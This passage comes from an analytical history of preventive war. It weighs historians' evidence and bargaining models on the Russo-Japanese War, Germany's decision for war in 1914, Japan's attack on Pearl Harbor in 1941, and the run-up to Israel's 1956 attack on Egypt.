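Japan therefore went to war without seeing Russia's last offer, an apparent failure of information. Philip Streich and Jack Levy nevertheless conclude in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905* (2014) that the commitment problem created by Russia's growing power explains the war better than private information does.

Poor information did play some part. Kato (2007), in *What Caused the Russo-Japanese War*, reports work by the historian Hirono Yoshihiko on Kuropatkin's visit to Japan in June 1903. An 1896 agreement let Russia station troops in Korea to guard its legation, up to the number Japan had there. The Russians saw such rights as something they could concede, but the Japanese did not really recognize them, so the two sides valued the same offer differently.

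Russia's ministers knew that they were risking war. Kuropatkin told the tsar in August 1903 to expect a rupture if the uncertainty in Manchuria and Bezobrazov's activities continued. In October he estimated that Japan could put 300,000 to 350,000 regular troops on the mainland. He published these warnings to defend himself against a charge that he had helped cause the war, so he had reason to select the most farsighted ones. Even so, they are strong evidence that at least some of Russia's leaders took Japan seriously.

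Kuropatkin also suggested a possible solution in his October memorandum. He argued that if Russia stationed no troops between the Manchurian railway and Korea, Japan would have real proof that Russia did not intend to seize Korea. This is the kind of bargain over power that Chadefaux describes. It would not have stopped the railway, but it would have kept Russian troops farther from the Korean border. The deal was possible in principle, but Russia's politics prevented it.

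### Control of Korea, and disorder in St. Petersburg

Some historians think the preventive-war explanation gives too much weight to fear of Russia and too little to what Japan wanted. The Korean government tried to stay neutral until the end, but Japan ignored its neutrality, made Korea a protectorate in 1905, and annexed it in 1910. According to Kato, Prime Minister Katsura's cabinet decided on December 21, 1903, that it would go to war over Korea as a last resort, but not over Manchuria. Politicians and intellectuals, however, talked mostly about Manchuria, where they could present Japan to Britain and the United States as the defender of free trade.

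Kato notes that people judge the war as defensive if it was about Korea and imperial if it was about Manchuria. "Defensive" seems generous for a war over who would control a third country. The cabinet decision is strong evidence that Japan was fighting over Korea, but it explains less about the timing. Japan had also wanted control of Korea in 1898 and had settled for an equal share. By 1904, however, Russia had an army in neighboring Manchuria and a railway that would soon be able to supply a much larger one.

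Kato cites research by Chiba Isao showing that even Katsura and Komura hoped for an agreement with Russia until the end of 1903. Ito Yukio argues that the conciliatory party in parliament might have kept the peace if Ito Hirobumi had not given up its leadership in July 1903. Ito Yukio also criticizes Nish for relying on published documents and missing how much support conciliation still had. Kato thinks the evidence is mixed on whether the two countries could have avoided war.

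There is a strong case that Russian policy was disordered. At a council in April 1903, the ministers of war, finance and foreign affairs all opposed Bezobrazov's plans, and the tsar agreed that war with Japan was very undesirable. The venture continued anyway. Kuropatkin complains that the finance minister, Sergei Witte, had his own railway, port, merchant fleet, armed boats and army corps in the region. Alexeyev assured Kuropatkin that he was holding Bezobrazov back, but Alexeyev himself stopped the withdrawal.

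This disorder made the commitment problem worse. Lamsdorff could promise restraint in good faith but be unable to deliver it, because other men controlled the troops. Japan therefore had reason to doubt Russia's promises even before the railway made it easier for Russia to break them.

### What Japan gained

The attack on Port Arthur gave Japan enough control of the sea to land its armies, though it did not destroy the Russian squadron. Japan took Port Arthur in January 1905, won a huge battle at Mukden in March and destroyed the Baltic Fleet in May. Bose (2020) points out that Japan opened nearly all its wars of the period with a surprise naval attack, as it did again in 1941.

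Japan won the war but probably lost more men than Russia. The ranges in Fandom's *Bibliography of the Russo Japanese War* add up to between 80,000 and 86,000 Japanese dead, including deaths from disease, and between 43,000 and 71,000 Russian dead. Japan spent roughly 1.7 billion yen, several times its government's yearly revenue before the war, and borrowed much of it in London, New York, Berlin and Paris.

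Under the peace treaty of September 1905, Russia gave up its lease on Port Arthur, the railway running north from it, the southern half of the island of Sakhalin and its claims in Korea. It paid no indemnity. Japan had eliminated two of the three threats that Levy lists, the fleet and the fortress, and had pushed the Russian army back into northern Manchuria.

Russia finished the railway around Lake Baikal in the autumn of 1904, during the war, and by that winter had about 320,000 men in Manchuria. Kuropatkin, the defeated Russian general, insisted that Russia made peace just as its army was at its strongest and Japan's was beginning to weaken. He may have been defending his record, and he left out how far the revolution of 1905 limited the tsar's choices. But the growth of his army suggests that Japan had been right about the railway, and that a war begun a year or two later would have been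 much harder for Japan to win.

Russia later built a second route to the Pacific entirely on its own soil. Far Outliers' *Trans-Siberian Railway to 1916* (2016) attributes this to fear that Japan might seize the line through Manchuria. In 1907 the two governments secretly divided Manchuria, giving Japan a share of a region it had offered before the war to treat as outside its sphere. Russia's military recovery soon worried Germany more than it worried Japan. In 1945 the Soviet Union took back southern Sakhalin and regained the use of Port Arthur. The war had postponed the threat by about forty years, far longer than most preventive attacks could be expected to.

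## Did Germany go to war in 1914 to stop the rise of Russia?

Japan's victory in 1905 left Russia with a defeated army and a revolution at home. Nine years later, Germany's generals believed that Russia would soon be too strong for them. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, its only important ally, against Serbia, even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, and Russia ordered general mobilization two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on Russia's ally France on August 3.

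There is good evidence that fear of Russia's growth influenced Germany's decision to go to war. Historians still disagree about whether Germany's leaders wanted a war with Russia or only accepted the risk of one, and about whether other governments reasoned similarly.

### Why German planners feared 1917

Russia's "Great Program" for its army became law in early July 1914. By 1917, it would have added about 480,000 men to a peacetime army of roughly 1.4 million. Germany's peacetime army had about 800,000 men after a large expansion in 1913.

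Russia was also building railways toward its western border. Its Polish provinces lay between German East Prussia and Austrian Galicia and had few lines that could carry an army. France agreed to let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year in Paris for five years, provided Russia built the strategic lines the French general staff wanted. Russia could send about 250 trains a day toward the border in 1910 and about 360 by 1914, and it planned to reach 560 by 1917. Most of the Russian army needed about a month to assemble, while the German army needed roughly two weeks. Russian planners hoped to reduce their army's time to about 18 days.

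*Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* (Moran, 2002) traces Germany's interest in preventive war to its war plan. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would send almost its whole army west, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. Until then its eastern provinces would be nearly undefended, so the plan could work only if Russia mobilized slowly. Each day that Russia cut from its mobilization left Germany one day less to defeat France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, estimated in 1914 that within two or three years Russia's railways would be good enough to defeat the plan.

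Levy points out that German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but doubted they could still beat Russia and France together in 1917. Levy counts the completion of Russia's army reforms and railways as a "step-level" shift, meaning a sudden change in relative power. Russia would have added the soldiers and track gradually, but the German war plan would fail once the buildup reached a certain point, and the planners thought they could predict when that would happen.

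Germany had therefore partly created its own deadline. Moran argues that Russia's growth threatened Germany's ability to launch a bold offensive more than it threatened Germany itself. He also argues that German leaders knew no one in Europe was seeking war with them. A government with a more defensive plan would have had less reason to treat 1917 as the last chance.

### The evidence for a preventive motive

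The most disputed document is a diary entry by Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, the head of Kaiser Wilhelm II's naval cabinet. It describes a meeting on December 8, 1912, during a war in the Balkans, when the Kaiser called in his military chiefs to discuss a report from his ambassador in London. Moltke said that war was unavoidable and should come soon. Admiral Tirpitz, the navy secretary, wanted to delay it for a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany was short of money and its opponents could arm faster.

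Müller wrote that the meeting had almost no results. The German text, Müller's *Der „Kriegsrat“ (Dezember 1912)*, shows that this disappointed him. He thought Moltke should have drawn the obvious conclusion that Germany should give Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war with right on Germany's side.

June 1914 came a year and a half after the meeting. Röhl (2014), in *War postponed*, treats the meeting as a decision to delay a war that the Kaiser had thought imminent in November 1912. Röhl also admits, in *Dress rehearsal in December*, that few documents on imperial Germany have puzzled historians as much as Müller's entry. The entry is strong evidence of what Moltke wanted but weak evidence of a plan, because the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was absent and the only action Müller records is a letter to the chancellor about influencing the press.

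In the spring of 1914 Moltke took his case to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow. According to Jagow, Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, that he did not know how Germany could cope after that, and that the government should aim for an early war. Jagow refused. Jagow wrote this account only later, so it deserves less weight than a document from the time, but it matches Moltke's known views and does not flatter the general staff.

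Jagow's letter of July 18, 1914, to the ambassador in London is stronger evidence. He predicted that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers, Baltic fleet and railways, while Germany's side grew weaker. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not run away from a fight if one came. He wrote this privately, in the middle of the crisis, a few months after turning Moltke down.

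Historians rely heavily on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's aide, for the chancellor's views. In an entry for July 7, the chancellor says that the future belongs to Russia, which keeps growing and weighs on Germany like a nightmare. The next day he says that Germany could win a war that came from the east, and that if Russia held back, the crisis might split it from France. But the entries for July and August are on loose sheets, unlike most of the diary, and the historian Bernd Sösemann argued in 1983 that Riezler had rewritten them. Karl Dietrich Erdmann, who published the diary, defended them. The entries are moderate evidence of the chancellor's mood but poor evidence of his exact words. In 1918, however, when he had reason to blame the soldiers, Bethmann Hollweg told the politician Conrad Haussmann that it had been a preventive war "in a sense," because the soldiers had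 said that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

German leaders also took care to let Russia mobilize first. According to Levy, Bethmann Hollweg wanted this because he worried about how Britain would react and thought the Social Democrats, the largest party in the German parliament, would vote money only for a defensive war against Russia. Moltke had come to agree that "the attack must come from the Slavs." This is strong evidence that they wanted Russia to take the blame, but only moderate evidence that they wanted war, because a government that merely expected war would have the same reason to look innocent.

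The Kaiser's note, "Now or never!", is weaker evidence than Moran suggests. Wilhelm wrote it on a dispatch from his ambassador in Vienna, who had been advising the Austrians against hasty steps. He demanded that the Serbs be dealt with soon and did not mention Russia.

### Did Berlin want the war it got?

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. According to the summary in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Fischer held that an unstable regime pursued an aggressive policy abroad and wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. Marc Trachtenberg went back to Fischer's documents and found many of Fischer's readings of them overdrawn. He doubts in particular that trouble at home pushed Germany toward expansion. The historian Stephen Schuker replies that Fischer's readings are usually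 convincing.

Fischer did not call Germany's war "preventive" because he kept that term for a war against a rival that actually intended to attack within a few years, and Russia did not. Levy calls this definition self-serving, since it helps Fischer present the war as unprovoked aggression. The objection is sound, because a motive depends on what the attacker believes about its rival. The best evidence for Fischer's view is the "September Program," a list of war aims that the chancellor approved in September 1914. It included economic domination of central Europe and pushing Russia back from the German border. But it dates from five weeks into the war, when German leaders were deciding what to do with an expected victory, so it shows less about why they had gone to war in August.

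The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany went to war mainly because it feared decline. In his account, Germany preferred a continental war even to a local war that punished Serbia, because 1914 was a good and perhaps final chance to fight before Russia became too strong. If he is right, no Russian concession over Serbia could have satisfied Germany.

Moran thinks German leaders had a smaller aim, which was to break the alliance between France and Russia through a confrontation in the Balkans, and that they accepted the risk of a continental war to achieve it. The historian Konrad Jarausch similarly described the policy as a calculated risk based on the illusion that the war could stay limited. Two episodes at the end of July support this account. On July 28 the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory answer to Austria's ultimatum and decided there was no longer a reason for war.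 On the night of July 29 Bethmann Hollweg pressed Vienna to accept mediation. But he did so only after Britain had warned that it might fight, and Copeland's supporters can answer that he was trying to shift the blame.

Of these accounts, the calculated risk seems to fit the evidence best. It explains why the chancellor hesitated late in the crisis, which Copeland's account has difficulty explaining, and it still gives the preventive motive an important part. Moran notes that no one in Berlin seriously expected Russia to make the concessions that would have avoided war. German leaders would have had much less reason to take that risk if they had thought Germany would be safer in 1917 than in 1914.

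In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark examines Serbian links to the assassins and the choices made in St. Petersburg and Paris, and concludes that no single government was to blame. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) write in *July 1914 revisited and revised* that the belief in full German responsibility is eroding after nearly a century. Trachtenberg goes further than Clark in arguing that Russian and French leaders also thought in terms of preventive war.

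Copeland answers Trachtenberg well by arguing that France and Russia would have preferred the existing order or a negotiated settlement, and mobilized only because they expected war within days. That would make their reasoning preemptive rather than preventive. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers, who had little political power there.

Schuker also argues that Germany's war was not preventive, because its leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Fearon's model of shifting power does not require such hostility. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks German fears about a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable, though a better policy might have dealt with them. Schuker's point works better as a criticism of German judgment than as a description of German motives.

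### Bismarck and the generals

German generals had urged preventive war several times before 1914. Moltke's uncle, also named Helmuth von Moltke, advised attacking France in 1867. Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia and then Germany until 1890, turned him down. France declared war in 1870, and Moran suggests that it could be called the preventer in that war, since it was trying to block German unification.

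In March 1875 France passed a law that enlarged its army's regiments. The elder Moltke spoke openly of striking before France was ready, and a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight. Bismarck probably encouraged the scare to frighten France, but he backed away after Britain and Russia protested. He told the emperor that he would never advise starting a war merely because an enemy might start it later, when better armed, since no one could predict the ways of Providence well enough. In a speech to parliament the next year, he compared preventive war to suicide.

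The elder Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, asked for war again in the winter of 1887, this time against Russia, which was moving troops toward its western border. Bismarck refused to attack or to promise Austria support in a war that Austria started. He thought that even a complete victory could not destroy Russia's strength, which rested on its size and population. He expected Russia to survive and, like France, wait for revenge, a danger he took more seriously than most of his generals did.

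Germany had a far better opportunity in 1905. Russia was losing to Japan and had a revolution at home, while Germany was quarreling with France over Morocco. Some historians believe that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the general staff, urged war with France, though the evidence is thin. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, and the Kaiser did not want war. A government looking mainly for a favorable moment to attack should have chosen 1905. Germany did not, perhaps because it had little to fear from a weak Russia. This fits Levy's expectation that a state with a very large lead can safely wait.

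### What had changed by 1914

Bismarck had worked to keep France and Russia apart. His successors let a secret treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and France and Russia allied four years later. Germany then tried to keep up by arming, but the 1913 expansion required a special tax on wealth, and the army still expected to fall behind. In terms of Levy's hypotheses, both main alternatives to war, diplomacy and arming, looked worse than they had in Bismarck's time.

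Austria-Hungary's weakness made matters worse for Germany. The empire's many nationalities were pulling it apart, and Serbia, which claimed to speak for the South Slavs inside it, had nearly doubled its own territory in the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Austria therefore had its own preventive motive. Williamson and colleagues recall that on August 2, 1914, the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart told American newspaper readers that the real cause of the war was Austrian fear of a Serb empire. Germany could lose the value of its only important ally if Austria did nothing, but it might have to fight Russia if Austria fought Serbia.

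The assassination at Sarajevo also removed two practical obstacles. Germany could not have been sure of Austrian help in a war over Morocco, but Austria would be involved from the start in a war over Serbia. The murder also gave the public a reason to fight. Early in 1913 Moltke had advised his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, to avoid a showdown with Serbia, partly because Germany would have trouble finding "an effective slogan" for a major war.

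The civilian leaders had changed too. Bismarck could overrule the generals because he did not share their belief that war was inevitable, but Bethmann Hollweg largely shared it. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, argues that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage and wars to be short, and quotes Bethmann Hollweg predicting a "brief storm." That belief would have made war seem less destructive. It cannot explain everything, because Moltke still wanted to fight even though he warned Bethmann Hollweg in late July that a general war would damage European civilization for decades.

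Germany and Russia never seriously discussed the shift in power between them. A deal limiting Russian troops or railways in Poland would have addressed it directly, as Chadefaux's model of bargaining over power suggests. But Russia also needed those troops against Austria, and France was financing the railways so that Russia could attack Germany sooner. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any of the continental governments gave to the terms of a settlement, even on Serbia.

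### Why did Russia not buy time?

If Russia's chances of winning a war against Germany were about to improve, it had strong reason to avoid one until 1917. Levy asks why Russia's leaders confronted Germany anyway. He suggests that one side may have misread the changing balance of power, that the two sides may have been looking at different parts of it, or that domestic politics may have mattered more.

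Russia's ministers seem to have understood the military balance when they met on July 24, the day after Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum. According to the memoirs of the finance minister, Peter Bark, the war and navy ministers said that rearmament was unfinished and that Russia could not count on being stronger than Germany and Austria. Both still supported a firm line. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, argued that earlier concessions had not made Russia any safer. In 1909 Russia had given way when Germany demanded that it accept Austria's annexation of Bosnia, and the ministers feared that another retreat would bring new demands.

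Waiting to grow stronger would also have weakened Russia in some ways. If Austria crushed Serbia, Russia would lose its main client in the Balkans, and France might begin to doubt Russia's value as an ally. Standing firm might avoid both war and retreat if it persuaded Germany to restrain Austria, as Germany had done in earlier Balkan crises. A second humiliation could also anger the public and endanger a government that had barely survived the revolution of 1905. This explanation seems stronger than simple miscalculation, though it relies partly on memoirs Bark wrote after the tsar's government had fallen.

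Snyder (2014) argues in *Better Now Than Later* that all the continental European great powers saw 1914 as a favorable moment for war. This is hard to explain with a bargaining model, because two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other. According to Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, in *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, he explains it by a combination of worries about allies and conditions at home. France is a plausible example. It could rely on Russia in a war that began in the Balkans, but less surely in one that began over a French dispute, and French voters might not keep the three-year military service law of 1913.

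Levy questioned the premise in his exchange with Snyder, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy, 2015). The Russian ministers' admission that their army was not ready supports his doubt. Snyder's claim is easier to defend if it means only that each power preferred a war in 1914 to a later war without its allies. A government can believe that and still prefer peace to either war. Germany differed from Russia and France because some of its leaders thought several more years of peace would be dangerous in themselves.

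### Eight months of success

Two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August 1914, before most of Russia's forces had assembled. Moltke took two corps from the western front to meet them. The troops already in the east destroyed one of the Russian armies at Tannenberg before the reinforcements arrived, but the French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne in September. The German plan had failed even though Russia's railways were still slow and its army unreformed. The generals may never have had the opportunity they were afraid of losing.

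Germany defeated Russia after revolution had broken up the Russian army. In March 1918, under the treaty of Brest-Litovsk, Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic lands, far more than German planners had needed to stop Russia's growth. By then Germany was also fighting the United States, and it lost the war in November. The armistice canceled the treaty eight months after Russia had signed it. The war had killed about ten million people and destroyed the German, Austrian and Russian empires.

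## Why did Japan attack a much stronger United States in 1941?

In 1914 Germany's generals believed they could win if they fought soon. Japan's leaders were much less confident when they went to war with the United States in 1941. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and Japan could not threaten the American mainland. Yet on December 7 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, much as Japan's navy had surprised the Russian fleet in 1904. Levy calls Japan's decision an important exception to the rule that weak states seldom attack stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead.

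Japan's leaders had been warned about the risks of a long war with the United States. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the Pearl Harbor attack, told the prime minister in the fall of 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. Record (2009) quotes this warning and several like it in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*.

The bargaining model can produce such a war. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9 and war costs of 0.2, a state with a 35 percent chance of winning now expects 1.5 from fighting. If its chance will fall to 20 percent, its rival will not need to offer it anything later, so waiting is worth at most 1.0, the value of everything at stake for one period. The state therefore fights a war that it will probably lose. If its chance today is below 30 percent, it does better to wait, provided the rival concedes everything for that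 period. If the rival concedes nothing, the threshold for fighting drops to 20 percent.

### Oil and ships

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded the rest of China in 1937, and allied with Germany and Italy in September 1940. By 1941 it held China's major ports and much of the north but could not end the war. The United States responded to the war and the alliance with export bans, which by early 1941 covered aviation gasoline, scrap iron, steel and copper. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt then froze Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch did the same.

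Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and to increase the pressure "now and then." But Japanese buyers needed government permits, and officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused them all. Roosevelt learned of this in August and did not reverse it.

Estimates of how long Japan's oil reserves would last depended on what officials counted. On July 29 the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) compared stocks with wartime needs and estimated that heavy oil would last about six weeks, ordinary gasoline ten weeks and crude oil four to six months, excluding supplies the armed forces already held. In September the board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, warned in his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial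 Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, thought the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In November General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, spoke of two years. Officials put the country's minimum need at four million tons a year.

Japan's navy also expected to fall further behind the American fleet. It had 70 percent of that fleet's tonnage in late 1941 and, based on existing building programs, expected to have 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by 70 percent, and the new ships would soon enter service. Japan was much weaker than the United States in a long war, but it was still stronger in the Pacific, where the fighting would start. It had ten aircraft carriers there to America's three when the war began.

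### From September to December

On September 5 Emperor Hirohito asked the army chief of staff, General Hajime Sugiyama, how long a war with the United States would last. *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* (Konoye, 1946) describes the exchange, which Konoye witnessed as prime minister. Sugiyama expected to finish operations in the South Pacific in about three months. The Emperor reminded him that in 1937 he had promised to settle the conflict in China in one month. When Sugiyama blamed the size of China, the Emperor replied that the Pacific was boundless. Nagano came to Sugiyama's aid by comparing Japan to a gravely ill patient who would decline without an operation. The operation might kill the patient, but it offered some hope of saving him.

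Konoye wrote the memoir between October 1941 and March 1942, when Japan was winning, so he was not yet excusing a defeat. But he had already lost office and had reason to present himself as the advocate of peace.

The official record of the next day's Imperial Conference shows that Nagano did not promise victory. In his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), he said that Japan would find American forces hard to oppose by the second half of 1942. He expected a long war, which Japan least wanted, and admitted that Japan had no way to break the enemy's will by invasion. He thought Japan's best chance was to seize bases and resources quickly and hold them, after which the outcome would depend on national strength and events elsewhere in the world. He also urged the conference to avoid war if it could.

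The Emperor read aloud a poem by his grandfather that asked why there was turmoil if all people were brothers. The conference still resolved to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that Konoye apparently did not take this as a decision to fight, but that Tojo did.

Konoye failed to get a settlement and resigned on October 16. Tojo, his war minister, replaced him, with instructions from the Emperor to reconsider the September decision. In early November the new government considered waiting or fighting at once, but decided to negotiate while it prepared for war and set a deadline at the end of the month.

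On November 29 the government and the Emperor met former prime ministers, two of whom, both admirals, argued against war even if the talks failed. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo says he told the meeting that the government had no definite plan for ending the war. It had considered mediation by the Soviet Union or the Vatican but had little confidence in either. The next day the Emperor told Tojo that his own brother had heard the navy wanted to avoid war. Tojo suggested that the Emperor ask the navy's leaders. The Emperor let the final conference go ahead on December 1 and said nothing during it.

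### The price of peace was China

The United States wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China and to loosen its ties with Germany. In its first November proposal, Japan offered to withdraw from China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for about 25 years. The second proposal did not address the occupation of China. In it, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once if the United States supplied oil, restored trade and stopped obstructing a Japanese settlement with China.

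Konoye had tried in October to persuade Tojo to accept a formal withdrawal and get much the same result by other means. Tojo answered that the stationing of troops was the life of the army and that the United States would become more high-handed if Japan yielded. A paper for the September conference had likewise argued that a better-armed United States would keep demanding more until Japan lay prostrate. This is the commitment problem Fearon describes, but it also gave the army a respectable reason to keep what it had conquered.

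American commanders wanted a temporary deal because they needed time to reinforce the Philippines. In late November the State Department drafted one, but China protested strongly, Winston Churchill supported the protest, and Roosevelt dropped the proposal. The reply Japan received on November 26 offered no interim arrangement, and Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii that day. A truce might have delayed the war, but it would not have resolved the conflict over China or halted the growth of the American fleet.

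### Calculation, fear of loss, and divided services

Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom Record discusses, argues that the decision was rational in the usual sense, because Japan's leaders weighed their options against consistent aims. He describes a long debate between "two repugnant alternatives." The *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941), a summary of discussions in late October, is good evidence for this. Officials saw diplomatic advantages in waiting until March 1942, since they expected Germany to keep Britain and the Soviet Union busy. They rejected the delay because the defenders of Malaya and the Philippines were adding about 4,000 soldiers a month and would soon finish 11 new air bases.

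The same officials were much less careful about how they would win. They hoped that Americans would tire of bloody island battles and accept a compromise, and many officers thought Americans were too soft and divided for a long war. According to Record, the Japanese army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy.

The oil figures also made conquest look less attractive than its supporters claimed. Konoye reports a Planning Board estimate that the Dutch East Indies would yield at most 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second, together less than a quarter of Japan's minimum need for those two years. In the same estimate, two billion yen spent on synthetic oil would produce four million tons by the end of 1944. Opponents of waiting thought this far too optimistic and, according to *Testimony by War Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, expected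 that output to take four to seven years. Tojo was on trial and had good reason to make the alternatives to war look hopeless, but even on Konoye's figures Japan would probably have run short before the new plants were ready.

Dale Copeland puts more weight on trade. In Levy's account of his argument, Japanese leaders feared economic and military decline because Depression-era trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from raw materials. This helps explain why Japan wanted an empire before anyone stopped selling it oil. An Imperial Conference approved the advance south on July 2, more than three weeks before the freeze, and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. But by then American export bans were largely a response to what Japan had done in China, so Japan's expectations about trade depended on its own policy.

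Jeffrey Taliaferro attributes Japan's gamble to loss aversion. Someone who faces a certain loss of $800, for example, may prefer an 85 percent chance of losing $1,000, even though the gamble loses more on average. Japan's leaders often talked this way. Yoshimichi Hara, who presided over the Emperor's advisory council, said that giving in to the United States would mean surrendering at once the gains of Japan's earlier wars against China and Russia. About 180,000 Japanese had also died in China since 1937, so withdrawal looked like a waste of their lives.

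The Japanese leaders' change of mind during 1941 fits loss aversion. In April, Konoye writes, the high command admitted that it was neither prepared for an advance south nor confident about one, and most leaders wanted a deal with Washington. By September they were ready to fight. But the embargo had made peace less attractive, so a leader with no special fear of losses might have changed his mind too. The evidence for loss aversion is therefore only suggestive. The idea is most useful for explaining why leaders accepted such poor odds and why they felt unable to give up conquests only a few years old.

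Rivalry between the army and navy explains why nobody stopped the decision. In October the navy privately told Konoye's office that it did not want war but could not say so openly. Navy Minister Koshiro Oikawa left the choice to Konoye. Tojo sent word that he would reconsider if the navy spoke up, but the navy stayed silent. The army regarded a war with the United States as the navy's responsibility. Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble* reports the historian Eri Hotta's similar conclusion that Japan's system let everyone avoid feeling responsible for starting the war.

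These explanations fit together fairly well, but the most basic cause was Japan's wish to keep an empire in China. Without it, Japan could have obtained oil on terms that threatened neither its independence nor its home islands. Record also sees Japanese aggression as the root cause of the war, though he blames Washington for demanding that Japan leave all of China when the United States had no intention of fighting for it.

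### How well does "preventive" fit?

In 1941, Japan's fleet was falling behind the American fleet because of a building program that Congress had approved a month after Germany defeated France. Japan was also running out of oil because the United States had cut off supplies in response to Japanese expansion. Japan could have restored its oil supply by retreating, but that probably would not have reversed its naval decline.

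The forecast of US naval growth would probably not have caused war in 1941 by itself, since Japan's leaders had known about the American building program for a year and still preferred a deal in April. The embargo alone would have given them a strong reason to seize the Dutch oil fields, but less reason to attack Hawaii that winter. The attack on the US fleet was therefore largely preventive, while the wider war was also fought for resources. The attack was not preemptive, because the United States was not about to strike, though Japan expected it to intervene once Japan attacked the British and Dutch.

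Morton thinks the United States might have stayed out of the war, contrary to Japanese expectations, if Japan had left American territory alone. He cites a February 1941 poll in which only 39 percent of Americans supported risking war to protect Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt privately promised Britain in early December that he would fight, but he still needed a vote in Congress. Japanese planners had considered attacking only the British and Dutch, but rejected the idea because American forces in the Philippines would be close to their supply lines and growing stronger each month.

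The attack bought Japan time to conquer Southeast Asia, but it failed as a preventive strike. The American carriers were away from Pearl Harbor, and the U.S. Navy repaired six of the eight battleships that were there. The attack also ended the domestic opposition that might have limited the American war effort. During the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589. Japan surrendered in 1945 and lost Manchuria, Korea and Taiwan as well as the territory it had fought to keep.

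### Sanctions that set a deadline

The embargo made Japan weaker every month, as a sanction against a rival is supposed to, but this also gave Japan's military leaders an argument for fighting before their fuel ran out. Acheson had reasoned that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He was right that war would be disastrous for Japan, but he overlooked that its leaders expected the country to keep weakening if it stayed at peace.

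Other American officials saw the danger. Roosevelt had said in October 1940 that cutting off oil would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, and the navy's chief, Admiral Harold Stark, advised against the freeze. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, warned in early November 1941 that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure.

Japan's case does not prove that sanctions generally provoke war. Japan had put up with bans on scrap iron and steel for months. Oil was different because the navy could not fight without it, Japan's reserves would predictably run out, and its troops could seize another supply. Continued oil sales, however, would have fueled Japan's campaigns in China and perhaps farther south. Whether a modern restriction, such as one on AI chips, carries a similar risk depends partly on whether its target could seize or destroy what it cannot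 buy, and on the terms for lifting the restriction. To resume buying oil, Japan would have had to give up conquests that its army refused to leave, so the embargo gave its leaders a reason to act quickly but no terms they would accept.

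## Was Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt a preventive war?

Israel had less warning of a shift in power than Japan had before Pearl Harbor. In September 1955 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he was buying a large quantity of Soviet-made weapons from Czechoslovakia. On October 29, 1956, Israel attacked Egyptian forces in the Sinai Peninsula under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which joined the war two days later.

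Finkel (2024) calls the 1956 attack the main Israeli example of a preventive war, but notes that Israel had other reasons too. *Israel's way to the 1956 war* recounts that Israel's government instead cited eight years of border violence at the time, and that many scholars accepted this explanation.

### The Czech arms deal

Israel had defeated Egypt and its other neighbors in the war of 1948–49, but the two sides had signed only armistices, and Egypt had more than ten times Israel's population. Estimates of the Czech arms deal vary, but they usually include at least 200 tanks, about 200 aircraft, among them MiG-15 and Il-28 jet fighters and bombers, and a number of destroyers, torpedo boats and submarines. Israel had a few dozen jets, none as good as the MiG-15, and no jet bombers. Egypt would need months to train crews for the unfamiliar equipment, but after that its bombers would threaten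 Israel's cities. Levy counts the sale as a step-level shift, like the completion of Russia's railway to the Pacific.

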